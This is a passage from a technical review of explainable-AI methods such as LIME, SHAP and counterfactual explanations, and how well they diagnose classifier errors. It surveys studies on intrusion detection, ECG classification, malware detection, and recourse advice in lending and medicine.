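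In the first report, the word "handpiece" had by far the most influence. Luschi and colleagues conclude that the classifier had learned to associate this word with information technology during training, but LIME alone does not establish this. A developer could run a minimum-modification test by deleting the word and checking whether the classifier's decision changes, and could then count how often "handpiece" occurs in the training reports of each class.

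The classifier was right about the second and third reports, which the experts had mislabeled. One described a communication fault that mixed up images, and the other described a system that froze while recording them. LIME had highlighted words such as "images", "system" and "ultrasound", which are reasonable evidence for the class and might lead a developer to doubt the label. But the researchers had to read the reports to find the labeling mistakes.

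Similar mistakes probably exist in the training data. Experts had identified 1,857 reports from the period as related to information technology, and the other 513,183 counted as unrelated, so any relevant report they missed was mislabeled. Rechecking only the apparent errors also makes the classifier look more accurate than it is, because a wrong label goes unnoticed when the classifier reproduces it.

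In the fourth report, about a medication reservoir, the words with the largest weights were "numbers", "34" and "various". Luschi and colleagues suggest further training so that such common words count for less. The weights do not show why these words became influential.

### Corrections that expose a shortcut

Counterfactual methods can also reveal spurious cues planted in the training data. *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations* (Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2021) explains errors by searching for changes to concepts instead of pixels. For example, an explanation might be that a network mistook a zebra for a dog because the stripes were faint. In networks trained on data with planted cues, the method identified the cue from a single misclassified image. However, it relies on concept activation vectors, the technique behind TCAV, so it can only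 find cues for which the developer has supplied a concept.

In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, Delzer and Bender (2026) used a search that changes the image itself. In one of their datasets, photographs of smiling people usually had a bold watermark and photographs of unsmiling people a faint one. Starting from an unsmiling face, the search sometimes made the watermark bolder and left the mouth alone. The classifier's answer changed to "smiling", but the person was still not smiling. They call this a false counterfactual, whereas a true one would change the mouth.

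This distinction works best on inputs that the classifier gets right. Suppose it has misclassified an unsmiling person with a bold watermark as smiling. A correction may fade the watermark or turn down the corners of the mouth, but the true class is unsmiling before and after either change, so the developer has to look at what the correction altered. The same search gives a clearer result on a correctly classified image, because if changing only the watermark flips the prediction, the new prediction is wrong.

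Delzer and Bender also tested whether false counterfactuals can help repair a classifier. In counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), a teacher labels the counterfactuals of the training images, and the developer adds the false ones to the training set with their correct labels and retrains the classifier. If the classifier then does better on images where the cue doesn't match the class, reliance on the cue was probably a cause of its errors.

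The researchers used nine versions of five image datasets. In eight versions, the cue matched the class in 98% of the images of at least one class, and the smallest groups had eight training images. The table gives some of the results. Accuracy is the average over the four groups formed by class and cue. The other methods had access to each image's group label.

| Task (spurious cue) | Before repair (%) | CFKD (%) | Best other method (%) |
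|---|---|---|---|
| Bright or dark square | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 |
| Smiling or not (watermark) | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 |
| Blond or not (gender) | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 |
| Stage of ovarian follicle (size) | 72.5 | 83.9 | 82.7 |
| Tumour or healthy tissue (hospital's colour cast) | 75.4 | 75.4 | 81.8 |

CFKD came first on six of the nine versions. This is good evidence that the counterfactuals found the planted cues, since only the false counterfactuals entered the training data. But the teacher was a second network trained on balanced data, which supplied the information the first network lacked. A human teacher would have had to judge four counterfactuals for each of about 1,000 images. Bender also helped develop CFKD, so the comparison is not fully independent. When CFKD failed on the tumour images, the researchers could not work out why, because judging whether a changed tissue image is realistic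 takes a pathologist's expertise.

The study also used spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) to look for the cues. SpRAy sorts attribution maps into clusters. Ideally, each cluster represents one way the classifier reaches its decisions. The maps came from a method that passes relevance backwards through the network, not from LIME or SHAP. SpRAy gave usable groups for five of the nine versions, usually after a person had drawn the clusters by hand. For the tissue images, it sometimes grouped pictures by a black bar found in only one class. Delzer and Bender treat this as a distraction from the planted cue, but a developer looking for unknown cues would want to see it.

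### Applying one correction to many errors

One way to test a suspected cause is to apply the correction for one error to other errors, which takes less work than retraining the model. *UniCoMTE* (Li, Sencan and colleagues, 2025) did this for a neural network that detects six heart conditions from electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity through 12 channels called leads.

For a misclassified tracing, UniCoMTE looks for similar training recordings of the true class that the network classifies correctly. It copies segments from such a recording into the tracing, each from one lead and one stretch of time, and searches for the smallest set that changes the decision to the true class. To test for a shared cause, Li and colleagues made the same substitutions in other tracings with the same true and predicted classes. Coverage is the share of these errors that the substitutions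 correct.

| Normal tracing misclassified as | Coverage (%) | Number of errors |
|---|---|---|
| First-degree atrioventricular block | 57 | 49 |
| Right bundle branch block | 49 | 34 |
| Left bundle branch block | 47 | 38 |
| Sinus bradycardia (slow heartbeat) | 58 | 32 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 43 | 8 |
| Sinus tachycardia (fast heartbeat) | 53 | 35 |

About half of the errors of each type can therefore be fixed with a single correction. The figure for atrial fibrillation means little, because there are so few tracings that one more or one fewer success would change it by more than ten percentage points.

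Coverage is a better test for a shared cause than averaging the changes, as Marino and colleagues did for network traffic. Suppose the detector flags ten harmless connections. For six of them, the smallest correction changes the service, and for the other four it lengthens the connection by two seconds. The service therefore changes in 60% of cases, and the duration rises by an average of 0.8 seconds. These figures could result from either two separate causes or one cause that involves both features, and lengthening the connections by 0.8 seconds might not correct any of the errors.

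If the developer instead applies the first connection's correction to the other nine, it might fix the five that also need a different service and leave the other four, for a coverage of 56%. A correction from one of those four might then fix the remaining three. The developer would then know which connections belong to each of two groups of errors. Measuring coverage tests whether one connection's correction fixes others, whereas averaging the corrections never runs the classifier on the result. Averaged attribution maps have a similar weakness. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) points out that combining maps across a dataset assumes that the cue is in the same place in every image.

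Errors may share a cause even when coverage is low. A minimal correction moves the first input just across the decision boundary, so it may be too small to fix a similar error further away. In the two-feature example, a correction that lowers the score by 2 fixes the connection with a score of 2 but not one with a score of 3. Heart tracings also have a timing problem, because heartbeats in different recordings do not line up. Starting from several errors in turn would show how much the result depends on the choice of first error.

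High coverage can also mislead, because segments from a clearly normal heart might hide the signs of disease in any tracing, whatever caused the error. A developer can check this by copying the same segments into tracings from patients who have the disease. If the network classifies those as normal too, the correction does not reveal what the errors have in common. Randomly chosen segments would be another useful comparison. *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning on Multivariate Time Series Data* (2020), which introduced UniCoMTE's forerunner, compared its explanations with random choices of variables, but Li and colleagues report no such baseline for coverage.

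Some of the 196 errors may also be due to wrong labels. The network misclassified only about 2% of the normal tracings in the 827-recording test set, so most of the errors must come from the 3,000 training recordings that the researchers added to have enough cases. The training labels came from a partly automated process, whereas cardiologists labelled the test set by consensus.

The corrections exposed faults in the training data. Because UniCoMTE copies segments from real recordings, some corrected tracings contained flat lines, probably from faulty sensors or detached leads. Li and colleagues then removed 821 recordings with almost no signal, all labeled "normal".

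## Faithfulness: does the explanation report what the model does

A developer who deletes training records or retrains a detector because of an explanation assumes that the explanation describes the model correctly. How to check this depends on the kind of explanation. A counterfactual describes how the classifier would label one changed input, so one query (a single run of the classifier on that input) can confirm it. If a developer lengthens the monitoring check to four seconds and the detector labels it "normal", this confirms that the detector would have let such a connection pass, however complicated the detector is.

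One query does not show that the change is the smallest possible. For a linear score, a formula gives the nearest point on the decision boundary. For a small decision tree, a developer can measure the distance to every branch that ends in the true class. Finding the smallest change is usually impractical for a large neural network.

A developer cannot confirm a feature weight with a single query. SHAP's weight of 10 for A₃ in the three-feature false alarm is an average of effects between 0 and 20, and most classifiers have too many features for a developer to check every combination behind such an average. It is easy to check that the weights 6, 6 and 10 add up to the score of 22, as SHAP guarantees, but 10, 6 and 6 have the same sum, so this check cannot show that each weight is correct. Researchers therefore test feature weights indirectly.

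### What each test measures

Local fidelity is how closely LIME's linear model matches the classifier's scores near the input. In the false alarm, the narrow fit had perfect local fidelity, but the wide fit did not. The developer should measure the error on new samples, because a fit can match the samples used to produce it better than it matches other samples. Local fidelity is less useful for SHAP, whose weights divide up one score and do not predict the scores of nearby inputs.

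A deletion test takes the features with the largest weights, replaces them with reference values such as averages, and records how far the score falls. An insertion test starts from a blank or unrelated input and adds those features. Deletion comes close to testing whether the features are jointly necessary for the score, and insertion whether they are sufficient. Researchers can also delete step by step and plot the score against the share of the input removed. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) does this by deleting sentences. An explanation counts as more faithful when the area under the curve is smaller, because the score fell sooner.

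*Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification* (Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues, 2025) used a related measure called faithfulness correlation. It replaces random groups of features and calculates the correlation between each group's total weight and the resulting fall in the score. A value of 1 means that the fall increases linearly with the total weight.

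The correlation can depend entirely on how many features the developer removes at a time. If the developer removes one feature at a time from the false alarm, SHAP's weights of 6, 6 and 10 correspond to falls of 11, 11 and 20, and the correlation is 1. If the developer removes two at a time, removing A₁ and A₂, which have a total weight of 12, lowers the score by 22. Removing either of the other pairs, which each have a total weight of 16, lowers it by only 21. The correlation is now −1, although the weights are the same correct Shapley values. A low correlation can therefore result from interactions that one number per feature cannot express, as well as from wrongly calculated weights.

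Stability is how similar the explanations are when someone repeats the procedure. If only LIME's random samples change, any difference is noise, because the model and the input are the same. If SHAP's background data change, the weights are measured against a different baseline. If the input changes slightly, a faithful explanation may have to change too, since the model may behave differently on the new input. Stability alone is not evidence of faithfulness, because a program that returned the same weights for every input would be perfectly stable.

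Agreement is how similar two explanations of the same decision are. The usual measure is Jaccard overlap, the number of features that appear in both top-*k* lists divided by the number that appear in either. Two top-ten lists with eight features in common have an overlap of 8/12, or 0.67. *Evaluating XAI techniques under class imbalance using CPRD data* (Rai, He and colleagues, 2025) adds a stricter measure that counts only features with the same rank in both lists. Agreement is weak evidence of faithfulness, because LIME and SHAP can both be right and still differ, and two methods can agree because they share a fault.

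| Test | Counterfactual | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the changed input | Confirms the new decision | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Local fidelity | Does not apply | Tests the fitted model directly | Of little use |
| Deletion and insertion | Unnecessary, since the correction is itself a test | Indirect evidence | Indirect evidence |
| Repeated runs | Show whether the search finds the same correction | Show sampling noise | Show sampling noise or the effect of the background data |
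| Agreement with another method | Weak evidence | Weak evidence | Weak evidence |

Instability also means something different for counterfactuals. If two searches return different corrections and both change the decision, both accurately describe how the model behaves. The difference shows, at most, that one of the corrections is not the smallest.

### Removing features creates unnatural inputs

Suppose a connection record gives the smallest, average and largest packet lengths as 40, 50 and 60 bytes, and the average packet length in the whole dataset is 500 bytes. A deletion test that replaces only the record's average with the dataset's creates a record with an average of 500 bytes and a maximum of 60. No network could produce this record, and the detector's training never required a sensible output for it.

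*Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* shows how badly this can distort a test of a neural network that looks for security flaws in program code. Deleting the 20% of words ranked highest by either of two gradient-based attribution methods lowered the score by about 72%, while deleting a random 20% lowered it by 88%. Random selection can't be a good explanation, so the fall must partly reflect the damage to the code. A deletion result is therefore hard to interpret without a random comparison.

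The same researchers propose tests that avoid damaged inputs. In one, they gradually train a model to respond to a planted trigger and save copies along the way. As the model relies more on the trigger, a faithful explanation should highlight more of it. In their example with an image classifier, the correlation between reliance and highlighting was 0.98 for a plain gradient map and 0.61 for LIME. The test can help a developer choose a method, but it requires retraining the model and does not check the explanation of any particular error.

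LIME and SHAP also run the classifier on unnatural inputs when they compute their weights. In *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026) prove that if two classifiers give the same answers for every connection record that obeys a set of rules, a method that uses only such records must explain both classifiers identically. A method that also uses rule-breaking records can explain them differently.

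For example, suppose a record stores the largest and smallest packet lengths and the range between them. One detector reads the stored range, and another subtracts the smallest length from the largest. They agree on every real connection, but SHAP can attribute the first detector's output to the range and the second's to the other two features. Each explanation is correct for its own detector, which helps a developer debugging the code. Someone who only wants to know which traffic causes false alarms doesn't need to know about this difference. Restricting the method to valid records removes the difference between the explanations, but also hides which fields the detector reads.

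*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes validity in its definition of faithfulness. An attribution must predict the effects of changing the input, and the model must have been trained on the kinds of changed input that the attribution uses. An ordinary classifier that was not trained on records with replaced features would not meet the second condition. A counterfactual with impossible values has a milder version of this problem. The detector does assign the modified record to the new class, but no real connection could have those values.

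Another way to avoid unnatural inputs is to retrain the model without the feature. Tolay (2026), in *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, did this with XGBoost, a classifier made of many decision trees, after its built-in importance scores had put most of the weight on one feature. F1, a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms, fell by only 0.00002. Other features can therefore replace the missing one in a new model, but the original model may still have relied heavily on it, so retraining cannot show whether an explanation of the original was faithful.

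### Results from security classifiers

*An Explainable Attention-Enhanced Deep Learning Model for Memory-Forensic Malware Detection* (Adejoh, Owoh and colleagues, 2026) compares LIME and SHAP on a neural network that detects malicious software from 52 measurements of a computer's memory. The comparison covers 100 test cases, half of them malicious.

| Measure | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in the predicted probability after deletion | 0.362 | 0.469 |
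| Top-ten stability | 0.888 | 0.731 |
| Seconds per explanation | 0.080 | 0.354 |

The average overlap between the two methods' top-ten lists was 0.651 (standard deviation 0.136 across cases), or about eight features in common. Two random lists of ten out of 52 features would share about two, so the methods identified many of the same features as important.

The deletion result is less clear. The researchers replaced the top features with their median values, which can create unnatural records, and they report no comparison with random features. They warn that the figures alone do not measure fidelity. Deletion tests also favour methods whose calculation resembles the test, as Chen and colleagues' loan example showed for SHAP.

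The stability figures do not show that SHAP is more stable than LIME, because the researchers varied different things for each method. They drew new background data for each SHAP run, but for LIME they changed the random seed, which determines the samples. A fair comparison would vary the same thing for both, or at least report how much each source of randomness contributes to the variation.

Kalakoti and colleagues evaluated explanations for 2,000 alerts from a university's security operations centre, which their neural network classifies as important or irrelevant. Besides LIME and SHAP, they tested Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which use a neural network's internal calculations to compare an input with a reference input. El-Mahmoud and colleagues tested the same four methods on neural networks for four intrusion datasets, including NSL-KDD. They also tested protocol-aware versions.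 The LIME version, for instance, samples values from real records with the same protocol and repairs any that break the rules.

The table compares the results. Monotonicity tests whether adding features in order of importance changes the model's probability as the weights imply. The last two columns give the average correlation between the size of the weights and how far the true class's score falls when the top features are replaced with averages.

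| Method | Kalakoti: faithfulness correlation | Kalakoti: monotonicity (%) | El-Mahmoud: standard version | El-Mahmoud: protocol-aware version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.42 | 60 | 0.28 | −0.07 |
| SHAP | 0.40 | 64 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.18 | 74 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.76 | 78 | 0.51 | 0.54 |

Kalakoti and colleagues used two measures meant to capture faithfulness, correlation and monotonicity. DeepLIFT did best on both, but the order of the other three methods reversed, with Integrated Gradients last on correlation and second on monotonicity. SHAP was slightly behind LIME on correlation in this study but far ahead in the other study. These results do not support a general ranking of the methods, so a developer would have to test them on the detector in question.

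For LIME, the protocol-aware version changed the sign of the correlation in five of 12 combinations of dataset and classifier. This does not prove the new explanations were worse, because El-Mahmoud and colleagues generated them from records that followed the rules but tested them by replacing features with averages, which can break the rules again. The explanations and the test may therefore have covered different parts of the model's behaviour.

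Repeatability also changed. In six of the 12 combinations, standard LIME returned exactly the same top features every time, while the protocol-aware version had an average overlap of 0.575. In the other six, the protocol-aware version was always more repeatable, with an average of 0.58 against 0.31. Standard LIME's repeatability thus depended heavily on the dataset. The paper does not give the random seeds or the number of repetitions, so it is unclear why a method that samples at random returned identical features every time in some combinations. It also does not separate the effect of the new sampling from that of the repairs.

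On NSL-KDD, the LIME and SHAP rankings for the same neural network were practically unrelated, with a correlation of −0.137, in contrast to the overlap of 0.651 in the malware study. The protocol-aware versions of DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients had correlations above 0.91 on three datasets. Because both used the same rule for choosing a reference input, El-Mahmoud and colleagues do not treat their agreement as independent confirmation.

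Kalakoti and colleagues also measured sensitivity, the largest change in the explanation among nearby inputs with the same predicted class. It was 0.36 for LIME and 0.02 for SHAP. LIME's higher figure may partly come from its random sampling. Tolay avoided this problem by using TreeSHAP, an exact method. Tolay made tiny changes to 100 network records that left the prediction the same and the confidence nearly the same. The average overlap of the top five features was 0.89 for a random forest, 0.87 for a decision tree and 0.78 for XGBoost. These differences reflect how the models' scores vary around each input rather than sampling noise, so an analyst should be careful about reading much into which feature comes fifth.

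Rai and colleagues found that the explanations from LIME and SHAP changed when they changed the proportion of lung cancer patients in a model's training data. Training on different data produces a different model, so faithful explanations should differ too. Rai and colleagues regard the change as a weakness of the methods, but it is a better reason to check the model again after retraining than to distrust either method.

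Some evaluations compare explanations with expert opinion instead of with the model's behavior. Kalakoti and colleagues asked analysts to name five important features and measured how many of them each method ranked highly. This comparison can be misleading for misclassifications. If the detector made an error because it relied on an irrelevant feature, a faithful explanation should disagree with the experts.

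None of these studies reports separate results for misclassified inputs, and there were few to examine. The malware detector got only about three of 8,790 test cases wrong on average, and the alert classifier got 15 of 4,000 wrong. To learn whether explanations of errors are faithful, a developer would have to run the tests on a collection of misclassified inputs. The measure used by El-Mahmoud and colleagues would also have to track the score of the wrongly predicted class instead of the true class, because removing the features behind an error should raise the true class's score.

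### Tests on language models

Language models raise similar problems. *ICE* (2026) tested two ways of attributing a model's answer to words, one based on attention weights and the other on gradients. In 18 of 56 English test configurations that deleted words, the attribution won fewer than half of its comparisons. Most of these cases involved gradients, which often gave the most weight to function words at the start of a sentence. Results also depended on the method of removing words and the length of the text. Explanations that matched human judgement were no more faithful than others. The study did not test LIME or SHAP. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026), which included a version of LIME, found that deleting the sentences an attribution method selects may have little effect, because a language model can produce a plausible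 answer from what it learned in training.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied SHAP to 116 features from a language model's internal activity. When the researchers changed these features directly, the size of the effects correlated with SHAP's weights at 0.26, but the weights did not predict the direction of the effects. This matters when explaining a misclassification, because the direction determines whether a feature supported the wrong class or opposed it.

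People can also ask a language model to write its own counterfactual. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found that the leading models of the time nearly always produced a change that altered their prediction, but the change was much larger than necessary. When asked for the smallest change, they rarely produced one that altered the prediction. Running the model on the edited text immediately shows whether the prediction changed, but checking whether the edit was larger than necessary requires a search for smaller ones.

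### What one explanation reveals about other inputs

Even a faithful explanation of one error may say nothing about the next. Günther and colleagues formalised this in a November 2026 version of their paper. They start with the set of models that a reader considers possible, such as all decision trees. Learning the prediction for one input narrows this set to *F*ₚ, the models that make the same prediction. Learning the explanation narrows it further to *F*ₑ, the models that also have the same explanation. The explanation is informative if, for a random sample *S* of other inputs,

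Pr( *F*ₑ on S ⊊ *F*ₚ on S ) > 0

"*F*ₑ on S" means all the combinations of predictions that the models in *F*ₑ can produce for the sample, and ⊊ means that these are some, but not all, of the combinations that *F*ₚ can produce. An informative explanation therefore has some chance of ruling out predictions that were possible before. An explanation that only repeats the model's score is perfectly faithful but uninformative.

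If decision trees can have any depth, SHAP is uninformative. Its weights for one input depend only on the average score and on the scores of inputs that share at least one feature value with it. A deep enough tree can isolate each of the other inputs in a tiny region and change the prediction there without affecting the weights. Two detectors could therefore give the monitoring check the same score and the same SHAP weights, but classify every other connection in a test set differently. Günther and colleagues prove this even for models that add up a separate effect for each feature, where SHAP recovers those effects exactly for the explained input.

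A counterfactual not proven to be the nearest is uninformative for the same trees and for continuous functions in general. It shows the class of one more point, but the points around it could still have any class. Both SHAP and such counterfactuals become informative when the trees have a known maximum depth.

A counterfactual that is provably the nearest is informative without any limit on complexity, because every closer input must get the original class. In the two-feature example, the nearest correction is about 0.89 away from the misclassified connection. If that distance is proven, the developer knows that the detector also flags every closer connection, so any harmless ones are false alarms too. But the usual searches don't prove that the counterfactual they find is the nearest, so in practice their results have the weaker status.

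A linear detector is the clearest case where it helps to know that a model is simple. In the two-feature example, a reader can work out the whole formula from the SHAP weights, the background averages and the score. The nearest correction also determines the decision boundary, which passes through the corrected point at a right angle to the change.

Günther and colleagues treat LIME as a variant of gradient explanations, which report how steeply the model's score changes at the input. They prove that these explanations are informative only if the steepness and its rate of change are both limited. The proofs cover explanations calculated from the gradient alone, but LIME with a wide kernel also uses scores far from the input. The result is therefore a reason for caution with LIME, but not a proof about its default version.

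The theorems for SHAP and counterfactuals assume that two random inputs practically never share an exact feature value. In NSL-KDD, many connections last zero seconds or use the same service, so the argument about SHAP does not apply directly. The definition of "informative" also requires certainty, so an uninformative explanation can still make some guesses more reasonable than others, and an informative one may reveal very little. For trees of limited depth, the proof uses a sample larger than the number of leaves, which can exceed a million at a depth of 20.

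Günther and colleagues prove that if one explanation is uninformative for a class of complex models, any finite number of explanations is too, so collecting more does not solve the problem. They recommend giving readers information about the model's complexity or stability along with the explanation. That information would also have to be trustworthy, since people who control a model can manipulate its explanations.

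A developer who has the detector does not need to infer its behaviour from explanations. If lengthening the monitoring check to four seconds corrects one false alarm, the developer can lengthen other harmless connections and count how many pass, as Li and colleagues did with heart tracings. Günther and colleagues accept that explanations can provide useful hints for this kind of debugging. The administrator whose connections are blocked by the company's system usually can't run the detector, and has no guarantee that the next four-second connection will get through.

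## Actionability: who can do what with the explanation

The developer, the analyst and the administrator can each do something different about the false alarm on the monitoring check, so each needs different information from an explanation.

The developer can correct wrong labels, collect more records of short harmless connections, add or remove features, and retrain the detector. A counterfactual used for this purpose changes only a copy of a record, so it hardly matters whether lengthening the real connection would be practical or even possible.

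The analyst usually can't change the detector, but can override its decision or write a rule that suppresses similar alerts. If the smallest correction lengthens the connection, the analyst learns that the short duration helped cause the alarm. But a rule that lets every short connection through would also admit attacks made up of short connections. Exempting the monitoring server's address would be safer, but a counterfactual, LIME or SHAP explanation can't include the address if the detector doesn't use it as a feature.

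The person affected can contest the decision or have a record corrected. Suppose the applicant in Wachter and colleagues' loan example earns the £45,000 needed for approval, but the lender mistakenly recorded £30,000. The counterfactual shows that correcting the record would reverse the decision, whereas a large SHAP value for income would not show this. If the record is right and the model is wrong, the applicant needs grounds for an objection, such as evidence that the decision depended on something irrelevant to repayment.

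### Advice to change oneself

Research on lending mostly uses counterfactuals for a different purpose, algorithmic recourse, which is advice on how to get a better decision next time. This makes sense if the refusal was justified and the applicant can become more creditworthy. An applicant who would have repaid the loan was already creditworthy. Earning another £15,000 would get this person the loan, but the lender would keep wrongly refusing similar applicants.

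Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven (2023), in *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification*, worked out how such advice affects the total number of errors. They assume that the classifier makes as few errors as possible and that everyone who follows the advice ends up exactly on the decision boundary, where both classes are equally likely. The result depends on whether the changes really improve people's prospects:

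- No real improvement: change in error rate = P(rightly refused and follows the advice) − P(wrongly refused and follows the advice)
- Real improvement: change in error rate = ½ · P(refused and follows the advice) − P(wrongly refused and follows the advice)

Suppose a lender refuses 100 applicants, 20 of whom would have repaid the loan, so it has made 20 errors. All 100 then follow the advice and are approved. If the changes make no difference to repayment, 80 of them default. If the changes do help, about half of the applicants, who are now at the decision boundary, repay, and the lender has still made about 50 errors.

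Only the wrongly refused applicants' decisions are certain to improve, and these applicants reduce the total in both formulas. But a lender that could identify them could just approve their loans. The calculation counts both kinds of error equally, which a lender might not do, and real classifiers are not optimal. Even so, errors increased in a large majority of the paper's experiments.

### Costs and fixed features

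Sometimes changing the input is still the practical choice, for example if the administrator needs the monitoring program to work before anyone repairs the detector. The explanation should then propose changes that the administrator can make with reasonable effort.

Fernández-Loría and colleagues build costs into their search. It starts with no changes and repeatedly extends the most promising combination by one feature, setting that feature to its reference value. When a combination changes the decision, the search checks whether a smaller part of it would have been enough. Without costs, the most promising combination is the one that lowers the score most. With costs, it is the one with the highest value of

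(original score − new score) / cost of the changes

A feature that nobody can change gets an infinite cost, so the search avoids it however strongly it affects the score.

The first explanation the search finds may not have the lowest total cost. Suppose the monitoring check scores 0.7 and the threshold is 0.5. Using a different service would lower the score by 0.30 at a cost of 3, and longer connections would lower it by 0.22 at a cost of 2.5. Either change clears the alarm. The search tries the service first because that change lowers the score more per unit of cost (0.10 compared with 0.088), even though longer connections have a lower total cost. An administrator should therefore compare the total costs of several explanations.

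Excluding fixed features can also hide the reason for an error. If a lender's model rejects an applicant because of her gender, an infinite penalty on changing gender keeps it out of the explanation, and she may learn only that a higher income would have helped. Someone contesting a decision may most need to see the features that nobody can change. The search therefore needs different penalties depending on whether the person wants to contest the decision or adapt to it.

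### Changes that depend on each other

Many counterfactual methods treat features as independent, which can lead to harmful advice. Bhattacharya, Vanherwegen and Verbert (2025), in *Show Me How*, give the example of a diabetes model whose counterfactual recommends intensive outdoor running to an 80-year-old with heart disease. Another might advise an overweight young patient to exercise less. They recommend changing only features that people can act on, then using fixed rules to filter out advice that contradicts medical knowledge. Their system also uses a language model to assess whether the remaining advice is practical. These checks can catch absurd advice, but they don't establish that following the rest would improve anyone's health.

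A counterfactual describes changes to a finished record, but a person has to change whatever produced the record, and this may alter other features too. For example, an administrator who lengthens connections may also change how many are open at once. The detector then receives a different input from the one in the explanation and may still raise an alarm.

### Advice that stops working after retraining

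Developers retrain classifiers regularly, and a change that works today may not work on the next version. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) shows that recommending a change can itself cause it to stop working. In the paper's example, a company's hiring model favours applicants with a master's degree in software engineering or a lot of activity on the code-sharing site GitHub. Studying for the degree makes an applicant more qualified. GitHub activity is normally an effect of programming skill, but applicants can fake it with software. If many do, the retrained model learns to ignore GitHub activity, and applicants who followed the advice to increase it are rejected again.

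The researchers compared ordinary counterfactuals with two other kinds of advice. Causal recourse is the easiest action that will probably change the prediction, taking the action's side effects into account. Improvement-focused recourse is the easiest action that will probably change the true outcome. In a test based on college admissions data, the acceptance rate of applicants who had followed ordinary counterfactuals or causal recourse fell by nearly 80% after retraining. The rate did not change for applicants who had followed improvement-focused recourse, either in this test or in the five artificial settings.

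The fall is this large partly because the researchers deliberately made effects easier to change than causes in their test. They also prove that advice to change causes can fail. In one case they constructed, the advice leads applicants who are less independent to get degrees, which makes a degree a weaker sign of qualification.

The same could happen to the monitoring check. If longer connections reliably get past the detector, attackers can lengthen theirs too. A detector retrained on those attacks may stop classifying longer connections as harmless, and the false alarm would return. Improvement-focused advice doesn't solve this, because the monitoring check is already harmless and has nothing to improve.

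### Whether LIME and SHAP can guide a change

LIME and SHAP don't propose a changed input, but a developer can derive one from their weights. *To trust or not to trust an explanation* (Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi, 2021) introduced LEAF, a set of tests that includes prescriptivity, a measure of how well this works.

The first step is to write the explanation as a linear model, *g*. LIME already provides one. For SHAP, the coefficient of each feature is its weight divided by the difference between its value and its background value. In the two-feature example, SHAP's weights of 4 and 1 become 4/2 = 2 and 1/1 = 1, the detector's true coefficients. The second step is to find *x′*, the nearest input at which *g* reaches the threshold *y′*. The third step is to run the actual classifier *f* on *x′* and compute

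prescriptivity = max(0, 1 − |f(x′) − g(x′)| / C), where C is the larger of y′ and 1 − y′

A value of 1 means that *x′* lies on the classifier's decision boundary, and 0 means that it is as far from the boundary as possible.

In one example, a neural network gave a fictional 49-year-old smoker a heart-risk score of 0.81. Amparore and colleagues used SHAP's three most important features to construct a modified version of her with a score of about 0.49, just below the threshold of 0.5. The prescriptivity is therefore about 0.98. One of the changes lowered her systolic blood pressure from 235 to 125.5. High prescriptivity therefore does not mean that a change is easy or that a patient could make it directly.

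A high prescriptivity doesn't guarantee a different decision either, because the measure treats scores the same way on both sides of the decision threshold. If *x′* has a score of 0.55, the prescriptivity is 0.9 although the patient is still classified as at risk. If *x′* has a score of 0.2, the decision changes but the prescriptivity is only 0.4. For someone who only wants to correct an error, the new decision is more useful than the prescriptivity.

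Amparore and colleagues compared six classifiers on data about personality and drug use, explaining 100 test cases for each.

| Classifier | Accuracy (%) | Prescriptivity of LIME and SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 58.3 | High, but LIME needs more features than SHAP |
| Logistic | 58.8 | High, but LIME needs more features than SHAP |
| Random forest | 78.8 | Moderate for SHAP |
| Nearest neighbours | 82.8 | Poor for both |
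| Neural network | 90.4 | Poor for both |
| Support vector machine | 92.5 | Poor for both |

On this dataset, the weights were a good guide to action only for the two least accurate classifiers. Both have linear boundaries, and a developer could have read their coefficients directly. Allowing more features in the explanation did not help with the three most accurate classifiers.

Explanations with higher local fidelity did not always have higher prescriptivity. For one person classified by a random forest, SHAP's linear model matched the classifier's decisions on nearby inputs less well than LIME's (0.375 against 0.762), yet SHAP had the higher prescriptivity. The paper does not report prescriptivity separately for misclassified inputs.

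*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) also gives a theoretical reason not to read SHAP weights as advice. It proves that for flexible models such as neural networks, SHAP weights alone can't guarantee a better-than-random guess about whether to raise or lower a feature. Suppose two detectors use only the connection's duration. Both give the monitoring check a score of 0.7 and have an average background score of 0.3, so the SHAP weight is 0.4 in both cases. But one detector's score may fall as the connection gets longer while the other's rises. The paper recommends running the model on many changed inputs instead, as a counterfactual search does.

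Counterfactuals have a related difficulty. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove that in general no method that gives one explanation per input can both always point to a useful change and vary only slightly between similar inputs. Suppose a detector flags connections that last between two and six seconds, and the administrator can change the duration by at most two seconds. To avoid the flag, a connection of 3.9 seconds has to be shortened and one of 4.1 seconds lengthened, so useful advice must reverse between two almost identical connections. The paper suggests giving several explanations at once as one way to avoid the problem.

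### Recommendations for preventing diabetes

*A novel method to derive personalized minimum viable recommendations* (Lenatti, Carlevaro and colleagues, 2022) compares counterfactual recommendations with SHAP and DiCE, using Canadian medical records of 2,791 people who later developed type 2 diabetes and 2,791 who did not. The classifier draws one region around high-risk patients and another around low-risk patients. For each high-risk patient, the method searches 10,000 points in the low-risk region for the one nearest to the patient. It can't change age or sex, or remove a diagnosis of high blood pressure.

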